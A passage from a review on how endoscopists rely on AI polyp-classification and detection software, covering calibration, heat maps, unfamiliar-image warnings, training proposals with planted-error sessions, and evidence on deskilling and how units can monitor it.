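| Score on the screen | Premalignant polyps per 100, calibrated system | Premalignant polyps per 100, overconfident system |
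|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 75 |

An endoscopist who reads "10" and leaves the polyp in place will be wrong one time in ten with the calibrated system and one time in four with the overconfident one. Even with a calibrated score, she can't know which of the ten polyps is premalignant. The score may also be useless for sorting polyps. If 60% of a clinic's polyps are premalignant, software that scores every polyp 60 is perfectly calibrated. A system calibrated in one clinic may not be calibrated in another where adenomas are more or less common.

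*Detecting, Localising and Classifying Polyps from Colonoscopy Videos using Deep Learning* (2021), an early laboratory study, found that accuracy improved when the program withheld a diagnosis on images where its confidence was low or its uncertainty was high. But calculating these scores took more than two seconds per image, which is too slow for live use.

Van der Zander and colleagues tested whether a calibrated score helps endoscopists decide, by showing some predictions with a score from 0 to 100 and others without one. Endoscopists who disagreed with the software followed its prediction less often when they saw a score, unless the score was above 60. The scale may have confused them, because a score of 5 means that the software rates the polyp as almost certainly benign, but it is easy to misread as low confidence in the prediction. They may also have been unwilling to rely on the software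 to call a polyp benign.

Across all conditions, endoscopists followed a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one in 244 of the 501 disagreements (48.7%). The researchers describe appropriate trust as common, but by the estimate above, endoscopists would have been right in about 71% of disagreements if they had followed every prediction. The same estimate gives a correction rate of about 40% and a retention rate of about 71%, close to the rates in the Barrett's study. When most predictions are right, a score that makes people follow fewer of them helps only if it steers them away from the wrong ones, and lower use alone doesn't show that it does.

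Knowledge of the disease may help more than a number on the screen. In *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists for the optical diagnosis*, Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025) tested how endoscopists use AI advice on early bowel cancer. They showed each of 78 endoscopists 35 videos of bowel lesions twice. The second showing came with an AI diagnosis that the researchers had made up, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The participants did not know this. Their accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.7%, but the share of correct treatment choices did not improve (67.6% before and 66.8% after).

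The endoscopists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in 4.7% of readings and kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice in 10.7%. Those who saw at least ten early invasive cancers a year, or who performed several advanced removal techniques, gave up fewer correct diagnoses. Endoscopists with higher accuracy in a pretest ignored correct advice less often, partly because they had fewer mistakes to correct. Made-up errors may be easier to spot than real ones, because a researcher can attach a wrong diagnosis to an easy case, whereas a real system tends to fail on lesions that look ambiguous to everyone.

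### Heat maps and convincing mistakes

A heat map colours the part of the image that most influenced the software's answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, works backwards from the label to calculate which regions contributed most to that label's score, and shows them in red.

In one of the best-known early studies, *Improved Accuracy in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jin and colleagues (2020) built a system with visual explanations and tested it on 300 images of tiny polyps. When 22 endoscopists knew the system's results, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, and that of the novices among them rose from 73.8% to 85.6%. The study only compared having the results with not having them, so it could not separate any benefit of the explanations from the benefit of the diagnosis.

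Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the position of the heat map can help reveal errors. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, they ran four algorithms on 2,133 images of 376 polyps. With all four, the diagnosis was more likely to be correct when more of the heat map lay on the polyp. Each additional percentage point of the heat map on the polyp raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.3% to 3.9%, depending on the algorithm. If the effect is steady across the range, the odds with a heat map wholly on the polyp would be roughly double those with one half on it for one algorithm, and nearly seven times as high for another.

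Whether the heat map covered the whole polyp mattered less. With the most accurate algorithm, the diagnosis was more likely to be correct when the heat map left more of the polyp uncovered, perhaps because that algorithm concentrated on a small, informative area. The researchers suggest moving the endoscope and taking a new image when the heat map falls mostly beside the polyp, but they did not test whether this corrects the diagnosis. Their algorithms were also weak. The best was right on 79.3% of images, but only 7.4% of the polyps were benign, so calling every polyp premalignant would have been right more often.

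A heat map that highlights the wrong area is a reason to doubt the prediction. Highlighting the polyp is only weak evidence that the prediction is right, because the heat map looks the same whether the label "adenoma" is correct or not. Thijssen and colleagues warn against trusting a prediction merely because its heat map looks accurate.

An explanation can even make a mistake more convincing. In *PolypSAM-Open*, Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) argue this about software that draws an exact outline round a polyp. If the program mistakes a wire snare for a polyp, it still draws a neat outline, and nothing on the screen suggests doubt. They did not test how endoscopists respond, but the loss of correct judgements in the earlier experiment on explanation styles, which was not about endoscopy, is consistent with their argument.

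### Warnings about unfamiliar images

*PolypSAM-Open* is an attempt to make software recognise out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those it learned from. Ordinary confidence measures can fail on such images. For example, a snare has sharp edges, so an outlining program can trace it with high confidence even though it is not a polyp.

Hasan and colleagues therefore measured unfamiliarity separately. Their program turns each image into a list of 64 numbers, which works like a position on a map. During training, it learned to place pictures of polyps close to one central point and pictures of random noise far away from it. The unfamiliarity score of a new image is its distance from the centre:

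score = ‖*z* − *p*‖

Here *z* is the position of the new image and *p* is the centre of the polyp images. If the score exceeds a limit, the program raises a warning. The program's training images contained no instruments.

The researchers then tested it on 120 images of polyps and 590 of instruments such as snares and forceps. They report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen instrument image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen polyp image. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5.

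| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same outlining program without the new module | 0.43 |
| New program, ordinary confidence in its outline | 0.51 |
| New program, distance from the centre | 0.95 |

The baseline program scored 0.43, which means it ranked instruments as slightly more familiar than polyps. The new program, using the distance score, flagged 79% of the instruments when its limit was set to raise a false warning on 5% of polyps.

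This is a laboratory result on still images. If 50 of every 1,000 objects the program outlined were instruments and the rest polyps, it would correctly flag about 40 instruments and wrongly flag about 48 polyps, so more than half of the warnings would be false. The program processes about six images a second, while endoscopic video runs at 25 to 30. Its warning might also flicker as a tool enters or leaves the picture. The polyps and instruments came from separate image collections, so the program may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

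Hasan and colleagues tested only instruments, such as snares. An endoscopist has little need for a warning about a snare she inserted herself. A warning would be more valuable for inflamed lining or an unusual lesion. Hasan and colleagues list blood, smoke, blur and stool among the conditions still to be examined.

### What to do when an output looks wrong

When the endoscopist suspects an error, she can first try to remove its cause:

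1. Wash the polyp and the lens, and suck away any fluid.
2. Move closer, bring the whole polyp into view and hold the picture still.
3. Inspect the surface under narrow-band imaging, then return to the light mode for which the system was built.
4. Let the software analyse the polyp again, for long enough to see whether the label settles.
5. If there is still doubt, remove the polyp and send it to pathology, take a biopsy or ask a colleague.

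Koh and colleagues recommend washing and a steady view to reduce "no prediction" outputs. The other steps are inferences from the studies above, none of which tested the whole sequence.

An endoscopist who expects a harmless polyp may rerun the software, moving the camera until "non-adenoma" appears, and then stop. If she has corrected an obvious fault, such as mucus on the polyp, the new label deserves more weight than the old one. But if she has changed only the angle, Matsumura's results suggest treating both conflicting labels with caution.

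The safest final step depends on the lesion. For a tiny polyp, it is usually to remove it and send the tissue to pathology. If a large or sunken lesion may be a deep cancer, removing it through the endoscope may be the wrong treatment. Matsumura and colleagues recommend examining such a lesion further with magnification and staining when the software gives conflicting results. In Barrett's oesophagus, the endoscopist can biopsy any area that worries her, whether or not the software has marked it.

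## Training: what has been proposed and what has been tested

Endoscopists could use recorded cases to practise recognising wrong AI outputs and deciding how to respond, before they meet such errors in patients. Several groups have proposed ways to teach this. When ESGE published its curriculum in December 2025, it knew of no study that had tested training endoscopists to work with AI. The most closely related tests seem to come from outside endoscopy.

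Most studies of AI and training test whether the software helps trainees while it is running. A few test whether trainees who learned with it do better later without it. Neither result shows whether training helps endoscopists decide when to follow the software, which is what a course on reliance has to achieve.

### What a course could contain

The proposals name components but give few instructions, so most of the practical detail below is a suggestion for running them.

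Most groups ask for teaching on metrics and limits. Mori, Jin and Lee argued in a 2024 article that better digital literacy would help doctors work with CADx, and the ESGE curriculum cites them in its definition of AI literacy. A unit could cover the essentials in an hour, using its own system. Participants would read the product's label and main validation study, calculate the NPV from the proportion of adenomas among the polyps the unit sees, and list the lesions that the developers excluded. They would then write down how often they expect a "non-adenoma" label to be wrong and compare their guesses with the unit's pilot data. Mori and colleagues recommend realistic expectations as a remedy for algorithm aversion, because users who expect some errors may be less likely to give up on the software after seeing one.

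ESGE also wants hands-on practice with approved systems. A new user could do her first 20 or so examinations beside a colleague who knows the product. She would learn what each icon means, how to switch the labels off, and how long to hold a polyp in view before the output settles. She would also say her own diagnosis aloud before reading the label. A week later, she would go through the pathology reports with her colleague to find out when the system was wrong, which she would not learn just by operating it.

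Roser and colleagues propose adding annotated failure cases. The teacher plays a clip in which the software made a mistake, stops it before the answer, asks what each participant would do, and then shows the histology with a note on the likely cause, such as mucus or an unstable heat map. El‐Sayed and colleagues want endoscopists to report polyps that the software missed or misclassified, and those reports could supply the clips. A course of only failures could cause algorithm aversion, so the teacher should also include cases where the software was right and most endoscopists were wrong.

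Roser and colleagues also propose simulation with immediate feedback, in which each participant diagnoses a polyp on video, sees the software's output, makes a final decision and then learns the histology. A similar format has improved recognition of lesions in capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. Ho, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, describe a 2009 study by Postgate and colleagues in which 14 gastroenterology trainees and 14 medical students watched clips and answered multiple-choice questions with feedback. The trainees' test scores rose from 49.5% to 62.1% and the students' from 29.5% to 46.7%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice. The test also measured recognition of lesions, not reliance on software.

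Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career endoscopists practise detection both with and without CADe, to learn when to act on its prompts and when to put their own judgement first. A trainee could alternate whole lists, using CADe on Mondays and not on Thursdays, for example. She could also record her withdrawals on the days without it and run the software on the recordings afterwards. Comparing its marks with her own findings would show her which polyps she tends to overlook and which ones the software misses.

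Barkun and colleagues recommend training that reduces mental load for late-career endoscopists, partly because, they say, "reduced fluid cognitive abilities" can make the software harder to integrate. Their 13 interviews did not measure cognitive ability. The late-career doctors complained of distracting boxes, so a software setting that shows fewer false boxes might help them more than a course.

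### Does the software help trainees while it is running?

Ho and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials of computer-aided detection (CADe) in less experienced endoscopists. Groups led by Repici, Lau, Yamaguchi and Yao ran the trials.

| Trial | Endoscopists | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repici, 2022 | 10, each with under 2,000 colonoscopies | ADR | 53.3% | 44.5% |
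| Lau, 2024 | 22, each with under 500 procedures | ADR | 57.5% | 44.5% |
| Yamaguchi, 2024 | 6, each with 0 to 20 colonoscopies | Adenomas missed | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| Yao, 2024 | 8 with no colonoscopy experience | Adenomas missed | 18.8% | 43.7% |

In Yao's trial, experts without AI missed 27.0% of adenomas. Novices with AI did at least as well, although the difference could be due to chance.

Lau's trial suggests that beginners gain most. Ho and colleagues, who include members of Lau's team, report a relative increase in ADR of 58% among beginners and 36% among intermediate trainees. They give the overall relative increase as 41%, but ADR rose from 44.5% to 57.5%, a relative increase of about 29%. The subgroup figures therefore also need checking before anyone relies on them.

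The results for diagnosis are harder to interpret. In *The Augmented Colonoscopy with Computer-Aided polyp Characterization (AC-CADx) study* (2025), trainees performed colonoscopies on 225 patients with GI Genius showing its labels. Experts later reviewed videos of the removed polyps without the labels. The main comparison covers the 223 polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and sigmoid colon.

| Who made the diagnosis | NPV for adenoma | 95% confidence interval |
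|---|---|---|
| Trainees with CADx | 90.2% | 85% to 94% |
| Experts without CADx, on video | 90.3% | 84% to 94% |
| CADx alone | 93.2% | 88% to 97% |

According to the abstract, trainees using CADx meet the American standard for diagnose-and-leave. Their result is just above the 90% threshold, but the true value could be several points below it.

The study also can't show that CADx helped the trainees, because it reports no results for trainees working without it. The comparison with experts can't show this either, because the trainees could wash a polyp and move closer, while the experts had to judge from video. If anything, the higher figure for CADx alone suggests that some trainees overruled correct labels, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

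Two smaller studies in the review by Ho and colleagues include unaided readers, though neither took place during live examinations. In the study by Peng and colleagues, six novices had an NPV of 88.2% with CADx and 50.0% without it, on 84 cases in each condition. In the study by Weigt and colleagues, three non-experts with CADx had a higher sensitivity than three unaided experts under white light (78.6% against 72.3%) but a lower specificity (75.4% against 82.5%). Under blue light, specificity was 62.7% for the non-experts and 80.4% for the experts. Ho and colleagues describe the two groups' accuracy as similar, but the non-experts would have removed many more harmless polyps.

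### Do trainees taught with CADe do better later without it?

The main evidence comes from one Polish centre. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists who had each completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with Olympus's ENDO-AID running and three without it. The researchers retrospectively reviewed the first 1,000 examinations each endoscopist performed after training, all without AI.

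| First 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with a sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Withdrawal time | 9 min | 8 min |

The difference in ADR was about five percentage points, with a reported confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6. That interval is too narrow because the researchers used a chi-square test, which treats the 6,000 patients as independent, even though the CADe training was given to endoscopists and each group had only three. ADRs vary widely among newly trained endoscopists anyway. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If the true ADRs of such doctors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average ADRs of two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least five points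 more than 20% of the time.

The researchers did not randomly assign the trainees to the two groups and had no data on the trainees' ADRs during training. The trainees also had different mentors, and in another study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees found more adenomas under supervisors who were good at finding them. One strong mentor in the CADe group could have produced much of the difference between the groups.

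Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, so even false alerts were useful practice. The longer withdrawals fit this explanation, but withdrawal time was missing for 38% of examinations. The study justifies a randomised trial with many more trainees. It also gives some reassurance that trainees can learn with CADe and still find polyps without it, since all three of those endoscopists later worked unaided to an acceptable standard.

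Evidence from other procedures is no clearer. A review by Ho and colleagues includes a study of endoscopic ultrasound in which eight trainees outlined pancreatic masses. The overlap between their outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.80 to 0.87. The reviewers' table lists these as scores before and after AI training, but they write in the text that the trainees were using the system when they improved. The scores would show that the trainees had learned something they could do alone only if the table is right.

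### Does training improve the choice of when to follow?

A trial of doctors using a chatbot comes closest to this question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received unaltered recommendations.

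Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three of six cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The loss would have been larger among physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

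Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial also measured only the harm from wrong advice. A doctor who learned on the course to ignore ChatGPT altogether would have avoided that harm but gained nothing from its correct recommendations.

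General clinical experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to replace training. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real product. Also, unlike endoscopists, radiologists reading mammograms cannot wash the lesion or look again from another angle.

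Changing the display may achieve some of what people hope training will do. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group was told the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A teacher could tell endoscopists a system's average accuracy, but the case-by-case rating works more like a second opinion. Because the group received both, the trial can't show which made the difference.

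Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with more experience of AI assistance rated its decisions more favourably. That experience may reduce aversion to AI, but a favourable opinion doesn't help an endoscopist recognise a wrong label. In their colonoscopy review, *Enhancing human-AI collaboration*, Introzzi, Zonca and colleagues (2024) propose basing training programmes on cognitive models of how people work with AI. This is sensible, because a course that tells everyone to be more sceptical would harm endoscopists who already reject too many correct outputs, as those in the Barrett's study did.

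### When AI should enter training

Supporters of an early start can cite Ho and colleagues, who conclude that trials of CADe in trainees support bringing AI into colonoscopy training, especially early in a career. Beginners miss the most adenomas, so their patients have the most to gain from CADe. Habits also form early. Orzeszko and colleagues cite work showing that trainees with a low ADR rarely improve after training, which makes the first few hundred examinations a good time to intervene.

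The case for waiting is that a trainee who has always had boxes on the screen may learn to check boxes instead of searching, and never learn to notice a faint change in the lining. Despite their enthusiasm, Ho and colleagues worry that trainees will follow the software's guidance instead of exploring, see fewer of the rare lesions it was never trained to find, and struggle when it breaks down. Mori and colleagues add that less experienced endoscopists may find it harder to verify an AI decision, and the mammography experiment suggests the same.

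Trainees seem to favour waiting before they use CADe. In *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of US gastroenterology fellows, nearly 82% agreed that every programme should offer hands-on experience with it, but most thought this should begin in the second year or later. These opinions are useful for planning a programme, but they are not evidence of how trainees learn.

ESGE's requirement of basic competency first has less support than it appears. Mori and colleagues cite Yamaguchi's trial as showing that CADe helps less experienced operators "provided they had basic endoscopy skills". But according to Ho and colleagues, the six trainees in that trial had done between 0 and 20 colonoscopies, and Yao's novices had done none. These trials suggest that the software can help complete beginners find adenomas during the examination, but they don't show whether beginners will learn to find them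 on their own.

The disagreement is therefore about whether trainees learn to recognize polyps from the CADe boxes or rely on the boxes instead of learning, and the Polish study is too small to settle it. A better test would randomly assign trainees to use CADe either from their first colonoscopy or only after they reach a set standard, then compare both groups' unaided performance after the same number of procedures.

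Until such a trial exists, the two tools should probably be introduced at different stages of training. A supervisor watches a beginner's examinations anyway, so using CADe in some of them carries little risk, provided that the beginner does others without it. The case for waiting is stronger with CADx, because a beginner has no reliable diagnosis of her own to weigh against the label. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis, suggests a staged approach in which the trainee commits to a diagnosis before seeing the software's. This would also give her supervisor a record of her unaided accuracy, which is a better guide than her year of training to when she is ready for the labels. Ho and colleagues call the same principle mastery learning, in which trainees move on when they reach a set level of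 proficiency.

### A session with planted errors

A course organiser could use a single session of about two and a half hours to test whether training improves reliance on CADx. The session would use videos of tiny polyps from the rectum and sigmoid colon, with histology and the software's recorded output. The organiser would include clips that the system actually got wrong, since invented errors may be easier to spot. Sessile serrated lesions belong in the teaching cases rather than the test, because the system classifies them as non-adenomas.

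1. **First test (40 minutes).** Participants watch 40 clips. For each, they record a diagnosis and their confidence with the label hidden, then see the software's output and record a final diagnosis. They get no feedback.
2. **Teaching (20 minutes).** The teacher explains how often this product is wrong, on which polyps, and which visible signs make an error more likely.
3. **Practice (40 minutes).** Participants judge 20 other clips in the same two stages, but now they learn the histology immediately, with a note on why the software was right or wrong.
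4. **Second test (40 minutes).** Participants judge 40 new clips under the same rules as in the first test. Half of the participants take the two sets in the opposite order, in case one is harder.

In each test the software is wrong on 12 of the 40 clips, the same proportion as in the later part of the mammography experiment. Six of the 12 errors come with a visible warning sign, such as mucus or a label that keeps changing. So do four of the 28 correct labels, because a sign that always meant an error would make the test too easy. The organiser tries out the clips beforehand and adjusts the selection until an average participant's first diagnoses look roughly like this:

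| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 21 | 7 |
| First diagnosis wrong | 7 | 5 |

With this mix, the software is right in exactly half of the disagreements, so a participant who always follows it gets 28 clips right, the same as one who always ignores it. Simply becoming more trusting or more sceptical gains nothing, so a better score after the label appears has to come from recognising when the software is right.

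The scoring uses the correction and retention rates, as in the analysis of the Barrett's study. These made-up results show how to read them:

| | Before | After: better choices | After: more trust | After: more scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 40% | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| Retention rate | 70% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Sum | 110% | 130% | 110% | 110% |
| Clips right, out of 40 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 28.7 |

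Only the result in the "better choices" column would show that the session had worked. Even then, some of the improvement could come from practice with the test, so the organiser needs a comparison group that takes both tests but spends the hour in between learning to diagnose polyps without software. If the session worked, the sum of the two rates should rise more in the trained group. Most of that extra gain should come from clips with a warning sign, because the course gives participants no way to recognise errors that leave no visible trace. If participants' first diagnoses also improve, they have become better at reading polyps, which is welcome but a different skill.

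The session has too few clips for grading individuals. Each participant has only about seven chances to correct an error and seven to keep a right answer, so one clip changes either rate by about 14 percentage points. A trial would need about 50 endoscopists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the table, and more if some clips mislead nearly everyone. That is too many for one hospital but feasible for a society that runs courses at its annual meeting.

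Before participants leave, the organiser must tell them that the test contained an unusually high share of errors. In the Barrett's study, the software was right in 77% of disagreements, not half. An endoscopist who remained as suspicious at work as the test required would reject many correct labels. A third test a few months later, with errors at the system's usual rate, would show whether she still had the skill and was no longer too suspicious.

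## Keeping unaided skill and monitoring use over time

An endoscopist who works with detection software for months may become worse at finding polyps without it, which researchers call deskilling. She still needs the unaided skill when detection pauses or the equipment breaks down, and for every polyp the software doesn't mark. Three studies have looked for deskilling in practising endoscopists. One found a sharp fall in unaided detection, and the other two reported no lasting loss.

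### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres in a trial of AI for cancer screening. The centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in late November and December 2021, and from then on the AI processor switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers reviewed records of diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to allow time for people to get used to the software. All the examinations were done by nineteen endoscopists, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

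Unaided ADR fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. ADR fell at all four centres and in every referral category, and only four endoscopists improved. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous ones) per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

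### Did the software cause the fall?

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes that happened at the same time can be mistaken for effects of the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room to take more people from their diagnostic waiting lists. Eligible examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust for this only roughly, because they didn't know the reason for referral in 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

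The measured differences between the two groups of patients don't explain the six-point drop in ADR. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause the drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 percentage points, far more than those medians suggest. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised ADR.

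Workload is harder to judge. The same 19 people did many more diagnostic colonoscopies after AI was introduced, but the paper leaves out screening examinations, so they may have swapped one kind of work for the other. We could tell from withdrawal times whether they hurried, but the study had none. Each centre also contributed almost exactly 200 examinations before AI, which is a strange coincidence if the study counted every examination in a fixed period. If the researchers stopped counting at about 200, part of the rise in volume is an artefact.

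The fall was very uneven. The later figures in this table come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

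Without centre 3, ADR fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 0.6. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why ADR fell most where it had been highest, but not why the average fell, because nobody chose the centres for having a high ADR that autumn.

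The date determined which examinations went unaided, so the days with and without AI that winter are reasonably comparable, but the winter's patients may still have differed from the autumn's. On AI days, ADR was 25.3% (186 of 734), about three points below the autumn figure, even though the software should have raised it. This could mean that the endoscopists were searching less well on both kinds of day and the software made up only part of the loss, or that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas.

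Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the season as a possible explanation. By contrast, Lenharo (2026) writes in *Nature*'s news report *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". But the researchers who conducted the study called it hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

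### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years of experience and still did 47% of their examinations unaided, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, their attention might return within weeks, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

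Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and put more effort into other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. That would be worthwhile as long as the tool is running. But the Polish endoscopists did no better with the software than they had before it arrived, so there is no sign that they gained anything in return.

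Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from their results that some trials may overstate the benefit of CADe. In most trials, the same endoscopists work with and without the software. If exposure to it makes them worse without it, the comparison group does worse and the software looks better than it is. This can't explain the gain in the American veterans' hospitals, where the comparison facilities never received the software.

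### Two studies that found no lasting loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital installed CADe in half of its rooms and divided patients evenly between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked ADR with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running score that rises when an examination finds an adenoma and falls when it doesn't. A lasting change in ADR therefore changes the slope of the plotted score.

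Endoscopists who had started with an ADR of 25% or more kept a high rate in the rooms without CADe, and those who had started lower showed no significant change there. Unaided detection did not decline over time in either group. However, the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used CADe, and three years of ordinary practice could have raised ADR enough to hide a small loss. The analysis also covers only a quarter of the hospital's 18,962 colonoscopy patients.

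In both the Polish and Japanese studies, endoscopists still did about half of their work unaided, so neither shows what happens to someone who uses the software at every examination for years and then has to work without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian group's prospective trial of CADe withdrawal in endoscopists with different levels of experience. According to Luo and colleagues, the trial found "no persistent upskilling or deskilling after CADe withdrawal", which doesn't rule out a temporary dip. Luo and colleagues don't give the trial's size, which also affects how reassuring the result is. With 200 unaided examinations in each period, for example, a trial would miss a true fall from 28.4% to 22.4% about seven times in ten.

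Mori co-wrote both the Polish study and the Norwegian one, and he told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the phenomenon. For now, a unit has good reason to watch for a loss of unaided skill, but the evidence is too weak to predict one.

### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with the software and one without it, in random order. This design is weaker if the software causes a lasting loss of skill, because endoscopists who use it first will carry that loss into their unaided period.

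A cleaner trial would randomise endoscopists to work either with the software or entirely without it for a year, then have them all examine patients unaided during the same months, so that any change in season, screening policy or patients would affect both groups. If ADR varied between endoscopists with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the trial would need about 19 endoscopists in each group, each doing 100 unaided examinations, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points.

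Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. The researchers could have a second endoscopist repeat some colonoscopies straight away and count the missed adenomas, to distinguish poor detection from a group of patients with few adenomas. They could also keep measuring ADR for some months after removing the software. If it recovered within weeks, that would suggest the endoscopists had become less attentive rather than less skilled.

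### What a unit should monitor

Without waiting for that trial, a hospital should track the indicators that ESGE asks for and audit performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. The table below lists these checks. Its right-hand column is mostly inferred from the problems in the studies above.

| What to record | How | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ADR with and without the software | Separately, comparing the same months of the year | Changes in patients, or a free choice of when to switch off |
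| Sessile serrated lesions found | Separately from ADR | Small numbers |
| Withdrawal time | Without the time spent removing polyps | Slow withdrawal isn't always careful |
| CADx disagreements | First diagnosis, label, pathology result | Leaves out errors that both made |
| False boxes | A few recordings each quarter | A change in the definition of a false box |
| Software switched off | Date, endoscopist and reason | Staff may forget to record it |
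| Version and settings | Date of every change | Updates that nobody announces |

Sessile serrated lesions need to be counted separately because ADR usually excludes them, as it did in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues cite Dutch research that linked detection of these lesions to the risk of cancer after colonoscopy.

A unit's ADR can fall because its patients are younger, even if no one's performance has changed. At the Polish detection rates for the two age groups, ADR would fall from 27.3% to 24.2% if the share of patients aged 60 or over dropped from 60% to 45%. To correct for this, the unit can calculate ADR for each age group and combine the two in fixed proportions, such as 60 to 40.

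Switching the software off can also distort comparisons of aided and unaided ADR. An endoscopist annoyed by false boxes may turn it off whenever the bowel is dirty. Her unaided ADR will then be low because of the dirt, and she will appear to depend on the software. It is also useful to know if endoscopists often switch the software off, because it can't help when it isn't running.

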